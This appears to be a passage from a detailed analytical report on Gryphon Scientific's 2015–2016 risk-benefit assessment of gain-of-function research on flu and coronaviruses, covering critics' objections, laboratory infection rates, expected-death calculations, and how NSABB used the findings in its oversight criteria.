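| Recommending treatments for seasonal flu | Informative, but other approaches may also work |
| Creating animal models of SARS and MERS | Critical |
| Designing coronavirus vaccines and drugs | Informative, but other approaches may also work |
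| Getting new coronavirus drugs approved | Critical |

The finding on vaccine production was among the strongest, but it concerned work that was never central to the dispute. Critics such as Lipsitch and Inglesby had objected mainly to making bird flu more transmissible, and someone could accept Gryphon's findings on vaccine strains and still oppose the ferret experiments. The finding also applied only to current production methods. Casagrande had told the board in May that new scientific methods could make GOF research unnecessary.

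Gryphon's conclusion about pandemic risk assessment, which bears directly on the ferret experiments, was more modest. Gryphon found that GOF results helped officials decide which animal viruses to make vaccines against in advance, especially when a virus had just emerged. Laboratory findings probably carry more weight at that stage because there are few human cases to study. Corey Meyer, who led the benefit assessment, went further in discussion with the board, saying that the research was uniquely critical for strengthening the predictive power of models, according to NSABB's minutes.

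For SARS and MERS, the main benefit was an animal that falls ill as people do, which researchers need to study the disease and test drugs. *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall, 2018) later described a case that supports this finding. Scientists altered mice so that the MERS virus could infect them, but still had to adapt the virus to the mice before the illness resembled the human disease. According to the essay, the funding pause slowed this work considerably.

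### No common unit

Gryphon expressed most of its risk results as ratios but described the benefits in words, such as "uniquely critical," so one could not be subtracted from the other. NSABB's working group noted that the two sets of findings were hard to compare. Even if the benefits had been measured in lives saved, comparing them with the risks would still have required a reliable estimate of absolute risk.

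An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the assessment did not estimate the probability of success. Suppose a line of research adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose the research could also speed up vaccine production enough to save 100,000 lives in a natural pandemic, which has a 3% chance of occurring each year. If the finding is certain to reach vaccine factories, the research saves an expected 3,000 lives a year. If the chance is only one in ten, it saves 300, and the research does more harm than good. The expected benefit and harm are equal when the chance is one in three. A list of obstacles can show that success is uncertain, but not whether its probability is above or below one in three.

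NSABB had asked for such probabilities. Casagrande said the analysis was qualitative because the benefits had not yet materialized. Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville had gone further at the December 2014 symposium, which he helped plan. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, he said that the benefits of fundamental research are impossible to quantify because the research is unpredictable. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) likewise wrote in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that no one can measure the value of research in real time. They proposed basing the acceptable level of risk on the importance of the scientific question instead.

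This argument is convincing for basic discoveries but weaker for vaccine production, where the benefit is a known product arriving some weeks sooner. Gryphon was already using BARDA's epidemic model to estimate deaths, and could probably have used it to give a rough range for the lives saved in those weeks. Gryphon could also have used the method it had applied to deliberate acts to calculate how likely a benefit would have to be to offset the added risk. The answer would have been very uncertain, but the board would have had a specific estimate to debate.

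The team also considered only risks that would arise within five years, but counted later benefits if they came from research done in those years. This is defensible, because an accident happens during the work, while a drug may take a decade to follow. But it favored the benefits by leaving out the lasting risks that Inglesby had pointed to.

Also, the people who bore the risks might not be the ones who benefited. Steve Eubank told the board in January that a pandemic would threaten the whole world while the benefits might not reach everyone, and Lipsitch said the benefits would go largely to rich countries. Gryphon had planned to judge how widely the benefits would be shared by looking at how earlier medical advances had spread.

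A safer method that gives the same benefit is the better choice however anyone values lives or knowledge, so some decisions do not need a common unit for the two. The critics had proposed a similar rule before the pause. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) cited the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, which they said permits experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits sufficiently offset the risks and those benefits cannot be obtained by safer means. Much therefore depended on whether Gryphon had correctly identified which benefits were unique to gain-of-function research.

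### The objection to the interviews

At the January meeting, three critics objected to the benefit assessment. Lipsitch said that it revealed major conflicts of interest and dramatically overstated the benefits, because the claims that the benefits were unique came from people who already did GOF research. Inglesby said that it mainly reflected the opinions of the research's supporters. He asked for counterarguments in the report and for a public forum with vaccine manufacturers and surveillance experts. Relman also thought the uniqueness was overstated, and asked whether Gryphon had spoken to researchers who avoid GOF work and use only alternatives.

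Meyer replied that all the interviewees did both kinds of research and used alternatives to reduce risk whenever they could. She said Gryphon had asked to interview people who used only alternatives but got a weak response. Casagrande added that the team had tried to interview researchers on both sides. In his slides, he acknowledged that the report did not name some of the authors in the debate, but maintained that it had addressed all their arguments.

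These replies show that Gryphon looked for opposing views, but they don't remove the bias. Scientists who use both GOF and alternative methods are well placed to compare them, but the interviews included few scientists who had found the alternatives good enough and had stopped doing GOF work or never started. They were the most likely to say that a benefit was not unique. Gryphon could read their papers, but scientists seldom explain in a paper why they decided against a different experiment.

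The bias matters more for findings that are hard to check, such as a researcher's opinion that a weakened strain would have given a less reliable answer. Anyone can check whether manufacturers use fast-growing vaccine strains, or whether regulators expect a company to study how a virus might become resistant to a new drug. Officials who use the results can also have a stake in them. Dan Jernigan of CDC told the board that GOF research helped with vaccines, treatments and the rapid assessment of new viruses, but his agency ran influenza laboratories of its own. Christine Grant, a board member, asked CDC for a list of GOF research that supported public health work and of opportunities it had missed, and Jernigan agreed to provide information.

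Evans (2018) raised a different problem with uniqueness in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*. He argued that a rule in HHS's 2017 review framework on replacing GOF studies with other experiments overlooked how different experiments can promote the same values. An experiment may be the only way to answer its question even though a quite different project would protect as many people. Gryphon's method partly allowed for this, since it compared faster-growing vaccine strains with adjuvants and stockpiles as well as with other virology research.

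### The cost of not doing the research

Researchers who supported the work had the opposite complaint. Kanta Subbarao of NIH said the assessment understated the risk of not pursuing research relevant to public health and ignored the consequences of the pause. John Steel of Emory University said it did not compare the risk of doing GOF research with the risk of not doing it. NSABB had asked for this comparison in its framework.

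Gryphon studied whether the properties that researchers create in the laboratory are likely to arise in nature, and told the board in September that this work was also relevant to the risk of not doing the research. If a dangerous virus is likely to evolve anyway, advance warning is worth more. But the team included this work in the benefit assessment, so it did not produce a figure to compare with the risk of accidents.

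Much of the harm from not doing research is the loss of its benefits, so counting both would count the same thing twice. To that extent, Subbarao and Steel's complaint was about the lack of numbers for benefits. Restrictions can also do separate harm, such as driving scientists out of a field. In a February 2016 supplement, Meyer and Casagrande reported that the share of one laboratory manager's time spent training people for high-containment work had fallen from 70% to about 5% since 2012. They also reported that a biotechnology company had suspended drug studies for fear of bad publicity, including types of study that the government had exempted from the pause. These are individual accounts, and the assessment itself did not include them.

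Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall's essay gives the fullest version of the practitioners' case. Their main example is the ferret experiments. Before 2012, nobody knew whether H5N1 had failed to spread among people because it could not, or because the right mutations had not yet occurred. They argue that the experiments settled that the virus could become transmissible among mammals, and that nothing else could have settled this. They were less confident about practical uses, and thought it unclear how much the experiments had helped surveillance, because a virus might become transmissible by other genetic routes and the same mutations had a different effect in another H5N1 strain. This concession carries some weight because they support the research, and it fits Gryphon's modest finding on pandemic risk assessment.

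In their essay, Imperiale and colleagues also argue that a full analysis must include the pandemic that GOF research might have prevented. They admit that this risk is even harder to quantify than the risk of an accident, but say it matters just as much because the consequences are equally severe. That doesn't follow, because the weight of each risk also depends on how much the research changes its probability. If the research makes a natural pandemic only slightly less likely or less deadly, the benefit could be smaller than the added risk of an accident, though it could be larger if natural pandemics are much more common than accidental ones.

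Imperiale and colleagues doubted that cost-benefit analysis could work here. They argued that imagining a global pandemic amounts to treating its harm as infinite, so that it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But the estimates in this dispute used finite death tolls, so a low enough probability could still make the expected harm small. They recommended prudence instead, by which they meant not acting unless one is sufficiently sure of doing more good than harm. Applying that rule still requires comparing the good with the harm.

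### What could have settled uniqueness

Answering the same question with both methods would have provided the most direct evidence. If experiments on weakened strains reliably gave the same answers as experiments on wild-type strains, researchers could use the safer method, and the claim of uniqueness would fail for that kind of question. If the answers often differed, the claim would be stronger. Some of these comparisons could have used published GOF results without repeating the riskier experiments.

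Few studies had compared weakened strains with wild-type ones. Meyer and Casagrande reported that researchers did not yet know whether weakened strains were good proxies, and that studies to find out were hard to fund and publish because reviewers did not consider them groundbreaking. Interviewees said that alternatives were less reliable, but neither they nor their critics therefore had much data to test this claim.

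Claims about surveillance needed a different test. Health agencies could have reviewed their past decisions about which viruses to make vaccines against, to identify any that would have been different without GOF findings. Or they could have asked two panels to rank the same newly discovered viruses, given only one panel the GOF results, and later checked which ranking was more accurate. Pandemics are so rare that checking accuracy would take a long time, but comparing the rankings would at least have shown whether the GOF results affected them.

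At the January meeting, Christopher Park of the State Department asked how the government could reduce reliance on GOF research, for instance by funding studies of other ways to predict a virus's behavior. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, wanted funding to test alternatives but doubted that it would be available. He said there had been little enthusiasm for funding basic work on a mouse coronavirus because it was not immediately relevant to SARS or MERS.

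## Criticism from both sides and the revision of early 2016

Some critics thought Gryphon's draft made accidents look too rare or too easy to contain, while Fouchier thought it gave laboratories too little credit for their precautions. Klotz sent written comments on December 30, 2015, covering only the chapter on accidents because he had less than a month to study a thousand pages. On January 7, Inglesby, Eubank, Fouchier, Relman, Dan Jernigan of CDC and Kanta Subbarao of NIH responded to the draft at NSABB's meeting. One of Subbarao's points led Gryphon to change its answer about which natural flu virus posed the greatest risk.

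### The infection rate

Gryphon's one absolute estimate assumed three unrecorded infections in 2,000 laboratory-years of mostly seasonal flu research. Klotz thought there had probably been more. In a paragraph that Lipsitch helped to write, he pointed out that many flu infections cause no symptoms, especially in people with some immunity, so nobody would record them. He also suspected that some laboratories had an unspoken policy of not reporting doubtful cases, because reporting one means time-consuming follow-up for an illness that will pass in a few days. He had no direct evidence of such a policy, but other BSL-2 laboratories do record infections, though they under-report them too.

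The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later made a similar point about incident reports to NIH. Laboratories had submitted them only sporadically, so many incidents probably never reached the agency. The missing cases also matter most to the public, because a worker with an undetected infection can carry it outside the laboratory.

Klotz also complained that Gryphon had left out both CDC's records of accidents with select agents and the agency's own 2014 accidents. Although none of these involved seasonal flu, they would be evidence about influenza accidents if, as Gryphon had argued, people make the same mistakes whatever pathogen they are handling. Ritterson and Casagrande later argued against relying on such records, saying that no American reporting system was complete or detailed enough to produce usable statistics and that nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

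The omission made little difference for seasonal flu, where Gryphon had assumed an infection rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year and CDC's records suggest 0.2%, but a large one for BSL-3 work. Gryphon assumed that the rate in a SARS laboratory was 0.03 times its seasonal flu rate, or 0.0045%, which is one infection in about 22,000 laboratory-years. The CDC rate is 44 times higher and is based on four infections, all of which happened at BSL-3, though none involved a virus.

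*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, a 2017 paper that discusses Gryphon's approach, notes that safety standards and equipment have improved over several decades, while new laboratories are opening under different regulators. The current rate could therefore be lower or higher than the rate in old records.

Fouchier objected that Gryphon explicitly ignored the extra safeguards that some laboratories use. His slides for the NSABB meeting repeated the reductions in risk from his 2015 letter. Gryphon's model did include several safeguards on his list, such as vaccines, antiviral drugs and isolation after an exposure, so dividing its results by his full reduction would count those twice. His objection was stronger for measures specific to his laboratory, such as airtight cabinets and a rule that staff work in pairs. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that some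 of the laboratories their firm visited had a strong safety culture, which probably reduced accidents a good deal, but that researchers had hardly studied its effect.

An accident at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York supports both Fouchier and his critics. The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of laboratory incident reports from NIH and found that a ferret infected with the reconstructed 1918 flu virus had bitten a researcher there. The school sent the researcher home to quarantine, and Fouchier's calculation requires that exposures be noticed and acted on in this way. But scientists and safety officers varied widely in how seriously they treated errors, so Fouchier's own laboratory is a doubtful model for others.

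### The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004

In a draft passage that Klotz quotes, Gryphon wrote that it was "unaware of any laboratory acquired infections in laboratories that study influenza or coronaviruses." Fouchier likewise told the board that nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant pathogens. This was wrong for coronaviruses, since at least four laboratory workers caught SARS in the year after the natural epidemic ended in July 2003.

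A graduate student in Singapore fell ill about two months after the SARS epidemic ended. He had been working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with SARS virus. In December a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS while cleaning up a spill in a BSL-4 laboratory, then attended a conference in Singapore before his symptoms began. In the spring of 2004, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill separately, and investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff had not fully inactivated. One of the two, a graduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

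Gryphon also said, more narrowly, that it knew of no infection at the 100 laboratories in its absolute estimate. That may still be true, since most of those laboratories studied seasonal flu, and all the SARS infections happened in Asia.

The infections are harder to reconcile with the figure of one in 22,000 laboratory-years. Even if 1,000 laboratories around the world had worked with SARS for that whole year, four infections would be a rate of 0.4% per laboratory-year, about 90 times as high. Gryphon could reply that it was modeling laboratories with proper BSL-3 practice, and that these workplaces had fallen short of it. But contaminated samples and incomplete inactivation are ordinary human errors of the kind Gryphon had built its fault trees to account for. One of the infections also came from a BSL-4 laboratory.

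The Beijing outbreak is also evidence about the next step in the model, from a laboratory infection to a local outbreak. Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal flu start a local outbreak, and it expected most people infected with a coronavirus to infect nobody, even if they mingled freely. One of the four SARS infections started an outbreak. If the true share were 2%, the chance of at least one outbreak from four infections would be about 8%, so the record casts some doubt on the figure but doesn't refute it. Infections that spread are also easier to notice than those that don't, so the true share is probably lower than one in four.

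Chinese authorities stopped the outbreak, which fits Gryphon's view that public health measures can usually contain wild-type SARS. Klotz and Inglesby thought the draft relied too heavily on that assumption. Klotz cited the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as an example of what happens in countries that cannot isolate people quickly. Inglesby recalled that SARS had infected thousands and killed hundreds before months of intense effort contained it.

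Inglesby also questioned Gryphon's use of an R0 of 1.4 for SARS. Sources he considered more authoritative put it at 3. In the simple compartment model without control measures, a virus eventually infects about half the population at an R0 of 1.4 and 94% at an R0 of 3. The higher value raises the estimated risk of work with wild-type SARS but leaves less room for a modification to increase it. In his slides for the March symposium, Casagrande acknowledged that some people held this view of SARS.

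### Klotz's recalculation

Gryphon had expressed its results mostly as ratios, so Klotz used its figures to calculate expected deaths from bird flu viruses that scientists had adapted to spread through the air among mammals, like those in the ferret experiments.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infection in a seasonal flu laboratory | 3 ÷ 2,000 laboratory-years | 0.15% a year |
| Infection in a laboratory with SARS-level precautions | 0.15% × 0.03 | 0.0045% a year |
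| Pandemic from one laboratory | 0.0045% × 2% × 20% | 1 in 5.6 million a year |
| Pandemic from ten laboratories in ten years | × 100 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | 7.3 billion people × 25% infected × 5% fatality | About 90 million |
| Expected deaths, ten laboratories for ten years | 1.8 in 100,000 × about 90 million | 1,640 |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | ÷ 100 | 16.4 |

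Klotz's arithmetic is right except for the return period for the ten laboratories. He gives it as 55,600 years, but his probability covers a whole decade, so the correct figure is about 556,000 years. This error does not affect the figure for expected deaths.

Klotz's death toll is in line with other estimates for a severe pandemic. Inglesby's slides quote a figure of 80 million deaths for an accident with a strain like that of 1918. An article that the physician David Fedson submitted to NSABB, included in its *Written Public Comments* (2016), cites an estimate of 62 million for a similar pandemic today. Klotz acknowledged that his 5% fatality rate is a guess. The World Health Organization's figure for H5N1 was about 60%, some scientists had argued for a small fraction of 1%, and nobody knew the rate for the adapted strains.

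The probability of spread is a weaker point. Klotz took the 2% and the 20% from Gryphon's results for seasonal flu, to which most people have some immunity, but few people would have immunity to an adapted bird flu. Casagrande estimated that a seasonal strain new to people's immune systems would be two to three times as likely to escape local control, and a similar adjustment would raise Klotz's result to between 33 and 49 deaths. But a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people at all, in which case the chance of a pandemic is close to zero.

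Klotz also borrowed the infection figure for SARS laboratories because he expected similar precautions. Gryphon's figure for pandemic flu at BSL-3 was more than three times higher, partly because Gryphon counted infected animals as a danger for flu but not for coronaviruses. Ferrets are central to this research, so the flu figure is probably the better choice.

These are the results if one input changes and the others stay as Klotz had them:

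| Change | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| One unrecorded infection instead of three | 5 |
| Gryphon's infection figure for pandemic flu at BSL-3 | 55 |
| CDC's infection rate of 0.2% | 730 |
| Fatality rate of 60% | 197 |
| Fatality rate of 0.35%, as in the 1957 pandemic | 1 |
| No 2% step | 820 |

The last row is Klotz's further factor of 50. To support it, he cited a 2003 paper in which Lipsitch and colleagues estimated a 10% to 30% chance that one infected researcher would start a pandemic, for a virus with an R0 of 1.3. Gryphon's 20% chance of a local outbreak becoming a pandemic falls in the middle of that range. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on how often a local outbreak would become a pandemic but disagreed about whether an infected worker would start a local outbreak. Removing the 2% step is too pessimistic, because isolation stops some infected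 workers from spreading a virus, but the SARS infections show that isolation can come too late. If 10% of infections started a local outbreak instead of 2%, the expected toll would be 82 deaths per laboratory-year.

Klotz repeated his argument that no ethics board would approve a project with such a death toll. The comparison is imperfect, because these boards protect the volunteers in a study and rarely have to consider a one-in-5.6-million chance of killing 90 million people who did not volunteer. Still, Klotz had calculated the 16 expected deaths a year largely from the assessment's own figures. A reader who found Gryphon's long return periods reassuring therefore had to explain why that number was acceptable or reject some of the inputs.

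### Objections from risk analysts

Eubank, who disclosed that NIH funded his work, objected to this kind of multiplication in general. He warned in his slides that the average of a product differs from the product of the averages when the quantities are linked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all laboratories are careful and half are careless. The careful ones have a 0.1% chance of an infection each year and a 2% chance that an infected worker spreads it. For the careless ones, the figures are 0.9% and 38%. Multiplying the averages, 0.5% and 20%, gives a 0.1% chance of spread per laboratory each year. Multiplying within each group and then averaging gives 0.17%, because the laboratories with the most infections are also the worst at containing them.

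Conversely, a calculation from averages overstates the risk if scientists take the most care with the viruses they fear most, as Fouchier maintained. Gryphon gave most of its inputs wide ranges, but these do not show how the inputs vary together.

Eubank also warned that averages can mislead when outcomes fall into two separate groups. Most introductions of a virus die out quickly and a few infect a large share of the population, so the average outbreak size describes neither. Small changes in R0 have large effects near 1. In the simple compartment model, a virus with an R0 of 0.95 dies out, while one with an R0 of 1.1 eventually infects about 18% of the population.

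He had another objection to ratios. According to NSABB's minutes, he said that the chance of an accident with a highly transmissible and deadly virus is infinitely higher in a laboratory that makes such viruses than in one that doesn't. Gryphon's ratios were finite because it compared a modified virus with a wild-type one. That comparison is right if the scientists would otherwise work with the wild-type strain, but not if they would otherwise do something harmless.

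At the March symposium, Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania warned that uncertainties rarely cancel out in practice. His warning matters most for Gryphon's comparisons between biosafety levels, such as the one between seasonal flu and SARS that Klotz's calculation depends on.

Charles Haas, the Drexel engineer who had asked in 2014 for more attention to exposure and dose, thought Gryphon had given up too easily on estimating absolute risk. According to the National Academies, he told the symposium that some data on laboratory accidents exist and that even poor data could have helped to put bounds on the risk. The available figures allow a rough calculation. With Gryphon's other inputs unchanged, its infection figure for SARS laboratories gives one pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years, and CDC's rate gives one in 125,000. Those are not true outer limits, because the other inputs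 are uncertain too. But the board would have learned from such a calculation which inputs affected the result most and where better data were worth paying for.

Haas also recommended asking whether more information would lead to a better decision. For some participants it would not. Klotz already wanted a ban at 16 expected deaths. A more complete accident record that raised this figure would not have changed his position, but evidence that safeguards cut the risk a thousandfold might have.

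### The 1918 virus as a yardstick

The summaries of the draft compared modified strains with the 1918 pandemic virus and found that nearly all carried less risk. NSABB's working group noted that this set a high baseline. Inglesby objected to the suggestion that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 was an upper bound, or that a smaller one would be less alarming. He argued that any laboratory-made pandemic deadlier than a normal flu season would be a shocking global event and would deeply damage science. An accident with a tenth of the 80 million deaths in his slides would still kill 8 million people.

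Jernigan, who ran CDC's influenza division and valued the research, also asked Gryphon to reconsider using 1918 as the standard for all pandemics, but for different reasons. He thought Gryphon's categories of seasonal, avian and pandemic flu did not properly account for differences in immunity, since a seasonal strain now circulating poses a different risk from one that disappeared years ago. He also thought the theoretical risk of an accident had received more weight than the real harm from seasonal flu.

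Casagrande replied that the full report let readers compare a modified virus with any strain they chose. This answers the technical complaint but is a weaker response to Inglesby, because few policymakers would work through a thousand pages to replace the summary's comparison with their own.

In his slides for the March symposium, Casagrande explained that the team had chosen the natural 1918 virus as a benchmark for "maximum allowable risk" because few people were then calling for an end to funding for work on it. He asked whether it made sense to suspend research that creates risky new strains while paying for research on natural strains that pose more risk. That would be inconsistent, but the government could resolve the inconsistency by restricting both. The Intercept reported that some people think nobody should experiment with the 1918 virus.

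Tony Cox, a risk analyst at the symposium, called this kind of reasoning a fallacy of coherence. In Haas's summary, past acceptance of a risk does not mean that someone making an informed judgment would accept the same numerical risk now. The earlier decision may have been a mistake, or the earlier work may have offered benefits that the new experiment does not. The risks also add up, so if a government accepts one experiment at the benchmark and then approves nine more because each is slightly safer, the total risk is almost ten times what it first accepted.

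Casagrande himself came to call the choice of any particular strain arbitrary. He wanted policymakers to set the highest tolerable risk for each level of containment, whatever the pathogen. Cox doubted that a fixed maximum would be useful either, because how much risk is worth taking depends on the benefits.

### Subbarao's correction

Subbarao told the January meeting that she lacked the expertise to assess Gryphon's methods, but that several of its findings had surprised her. The draft described people as having no widespread immunity to the 1918 virus. Her slide noted that they do have it after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The 2009 virus resembles the 1918 virus closely enough for infection with one to protect against the other. She suggested that the section on pandemic strains should cover only H2N2, the type of flu behind the 1957 pandemic. H2N2 stopped circulating in 1968, so most younger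 people have never been exposed to it.

Gryphon Scientific then estimated how many people had some protection. Blood surveys suggested that the 2009 virus had infected about 21% of the world's population in its first season. The team calculated the ratio of those infections to the cases reported to the World Health Organization, and applied it to the reported cases in each later season. This gave a total of 2.3 billion infections, or 31% of the population in early 2016. The method counts anyone infected twice as two people and assumes that everyone infected since 2009 was still alive, so it probably overstates natural exposure. The 31% also excludes vaccination, which would raise the share of people with some protection.

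The evidence for protection came mostly from animals. In a 2010 study, all five mice vaccinated against the 2009 strain survived exposure to the 1918 virus, while all five unvaccinated mice died. Serum taken from three people after they received that vaccine also saved mice, but serum taken from the same people before vaccination did not. Many of the protected mice still had virus in their lungs, so the evidence was stronger for preventing death than infection. In ferrets, vaccination cut the peak amount of virus in the nose about 80-fold, which suggests that it also reduces spread. No animal study had tested the protection provided by natural infection, but Gryphon reasoned that it would be at least as strong as that from vaccination because infection provokes a stronger immune response.

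The revised analysis replaced 1918 with 1957 as the riskiest natural pandemic strain. Casagrande's slides give the comparison:

| | 1918 virus today | 1957 virus today |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | About 1.2 | About 1.7 |
| Case fatality rate | Up to 5% | 0.35% |

He reported that the 1957 virus would cause more than 100 times as many cases worldwide but be a tenth as deadly, which implies roughly ten times as many deaths.

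The factor of 100 is surprisingly large for this difference in R0. In the simple compartment model, an unchecked virus infects about 31% of people at an R0 of 1.2 and 69% at 1.7, a little over twice as many. The 1918 virus would still kill about six times more people than the 1957 virus in that model. Much of the difference in Gryphon's model probably came from control measures. Cutting contacts by 17% stops a virus with an R0 of 1.2, but one with an R0 of 1.7 requires a cut of about 41%. If so, the new ranking depends on people changing their behavior, and Inglesby had told the board that there was no evidence such changes could alter the course of a flu pandemic. The immunity data clearly showed that the draft had overstated the risk from the 1918 virus, but they were not enough to show that the 1957 virus was worse.

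Changing the comparator also changed what the main finding implied. The draft's threshold of a 5% fatality rate came from the 1918 virus. By the same reasoning, a strain that spreads as well as the 1957 virus exceeds the new benchmark if its fatality rate is above 0.35%. The correction, which made work on the natural 1918 virus look safer, therefore made some modified strains look worse by comparison.

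Gryphon had missed the point despite eight months of work, 86 interviews and a specialist adviser on epidemics. The information was publicly available, since the mouse studies had been in print for about five years, but Subbarao knew the field well enough to see which published facts mattered. This is a limit of interactional expertise, because an outsider may be able to understand the answer to a question about immunity but not think to ask the question.

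She found other, similar oddities. For example, the draft attributed most coronavirus infections in BSL-3 laboratories to airborne virus, yet it found that failing to wash hands had the largest effect on whether an infected person would mingle with the community. The two findings may be compatible, because a worker might not notice contaminated hands and so would not isolate, but someone who knew the work could see that they needed an explanation.

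Subbarao was not neutral. She worked for the agency that had commissioned the study, and she thought the research could continue with more oversight. Her interest matters less here than in the dispute over benefits because Gryphon checked her claim against published evidence and put its calculation in a public supplement. Gryphon had presented its main results to NSABB's working group in November, but the error remained until a virologist read the draft for the January panel. The episode is a good argument for having specialists review a draft before its summary reaches policymakers, and for having the outside analysts verify what the specialists tell them.

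Haas concluded more generally that a risk assessment should be a living document, open to new information. Gryphon updated its assessment quickly, with an infection count that runs to the fifth week of 2016, about a month after Subbarao spoke.

### Casagrande on the absolute estimates

Casagrande did not defend Gryphon's absolute estimates against critics on either side. He had told the board in January that the estimates were the weakest part of the study and no basis for policy, and that it would be more useful to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

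By March he was just as frank about the limits of ratios. He asked whether making a virus 100 times riskier was enough reason to refuse funding when the starting risk was low, and whether ten times was enough if scientists down the hall were working with a more dangerous natural strain. A ratio can show that a modified virus needs stricter precautions than its parent. He did not think either a ratio or an absolute estimate could show whether an experiment's benefits were worth the risk.

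He still wanted good absolute numbers. A year later, he and Ritterson argued that such numbers would let regulators define each biosafety level by the maximum risk it allows, and compare laboratory work with other hazardous industries. They thought Gryphon's inability to supply these numbers had left the acceptable baseline unresolved and distracted people from the policy questions. In their view, $5 million a year for research on accidents, about a tenth of 1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, would do much to fill the gap.

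## How the advisory board and the government used the assessment, 2016–2017

By the spring of 2016, NSABB had Gryphon's thousand-page assessment, a revised version and a long list of objections, and it had to advise the government on how to decide which experiments to fund. The board agreed with Gryphon that only a few kinds of gain-of-function research add much risk. But it did not base any criterion for reviewing or funding a study on the firm's numbers, and neither did the officials who wrote the policies that ended the funding pause in 2017.

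### What the working group thought of the assessment

A working group of 18 board members studied the results. In its December 2015 working paper, the group called the assessment thorough and extensive and judged that it had achieved its goals (NSABB, 2015). In its May 2016 draft, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, the group repeated the praise but judged that the assessment had "largely" achieved its goals (NSABB, 2016).

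Both documents listed similar limits: scarce data, ratios that were hard to interpret, the high baseline set by the 1918 virus, and benefits that nobody could compare directly with the risks. Gryphon also had not always made clear how reliable its interview evidence was, and had examined the risks of alternative experiments less thoroughly than their benefits. In May the group added that the study covered only the kinds of laboratories the federal government traditionally funds.

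The group also wrote that Gryphon lacked the data to include the probabilities of accidents that start an outbreak. That isn't quite right, because the fault trees consist largely of such probabilities. The remark suggests that this part of the model had little influence on the group's thinking.

The group used the results mainly to sort experiments. It treated a five- to tenfold increase in risk as substantial and a twofold increase as within the margin of error. It therefore had little concern about adapting human viruses to laboratory animals, making weakened vaccine strains grow faster, or the routine studies that help officials choose each year's flu vaccine.

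Gryphon's revision of early 2016 had little visible effect on the group's May draft. The group acknowledged there that Gryphon had "initially" chosen the 1918 virus as its comparator for pandemic flu. But it still cited the December version of the assessment and reported that no modification greatly increased the risk of a pandemic strain, a result that depended on the 1918 comparison.

### From three criteria to two

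The group's first finding, in both documents, was that only a small subset of studies carries enough risk to need additional oversight. This idea predated Gryphon's assessment. Speakers at the December 2014 symposium had complained that "gain of function" was too broad a term, which, according to the working paper, prompted the group to look for a smaller category. The group cited Gryphon's results as evidence that such a category existed.

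The category became "GOF research of concern". In December 2015 a study belonged to it if it could produce a pathogen with all three of these attributes:

- It is highly transmissible in a relevant mammal.
- It is highly virulent in a relevant mammal.
- It is likely to resist control measures, or to spread among people more easily than strains already in circulation.

*Discussion of NSABB Preliminary Findings and Draft Recommendations*, by the group's co-chairs (Berns and Kanabrocki, 2016), presented these attributes to the board in January. Lipsitch supported the focus on a small category but objected to the emphasis on control measures, because their effect is uncertain and most of the world has no access to them. If a deadly, contagious virus responded to a vaccine that only a few rich countries stockpile, a researcher could argue that the virus is controllable and that the study needs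 no extra review. The working paper already partly addressed this problem by discounting measures too scarce for widespread use, but an applicant could still have argued over what counted as scarce. Jill Taylor, who directed New York State's public health laboratory, supported all three attributes but warned that a pathogen with only one or two of them could still be dangerous.

In May the group reduced the list to two attributes. The pathogen must be likely to be highly transmissible and capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" among people, and it must be likely to be highly virulent in people. Control measures became a factor reviewers could consider under the first attribute, and the draft now specified that a shortage of vaccines or drugs anywhere in the world could count. The new version also defined both attributes in terms of people and treated animal experiments as evidence. That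 is closer to what matters, but it leaves reviewers to infer from ferret results what would happen in people, which Casagrande had said no formula could do.

Gryphon's staff helped to test the definition. In March, *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) described hypothetical projects that might or might not meet it. At the board's final meeting on May 24, Meyer pointed out that the definition could include a study that added a marker gene to the SARS virus without making it more dangerous. According to the meeting summary by NSABB (2016), the board replied that it meant the definition to cover pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and left individual cases to institutions and agencies. It then adopted the report unanimously, with minor edits.

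### No number in the criteria

Neither version of the criteria contains a probability, a reproduction number or a case fatality rate. The May draft describes a highly virulent pathogen as one that could cause severe disease or have a high case fatality rate. Gryphon's main finding included a figure that could have been used, a 5% threshold for strains that spread like a pandemic virus.

There were good reasons to leave that figure out. Gryphon's switch to the 1957 virus as its benchmark lowered the threshold to 0.35%, so a rule written in January would have been out of date by April. Even with a figure in the rule, reviewers would have had to guess whether a new virus would exceed it, because nobody can measure the fatality rate of a virus that does not yet exist.

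Without a figure, reviewers can judge the same virus differently. A hypothetical virus that spread like the 1957 strain and killed 1% of those it infected would be about three times as deadly as the strain that Gryphon's final version treated as the riskiest natural one. But a reviewer used to H5N1's 60% fatality rate might not call 1% high. Patrick Fitch, a board member, proposed that the government collect and share the decisions of the institutional committees that review such work. The board discussed the possibility that one committee would flag a study that another would pass, and it added his proposal to the report.

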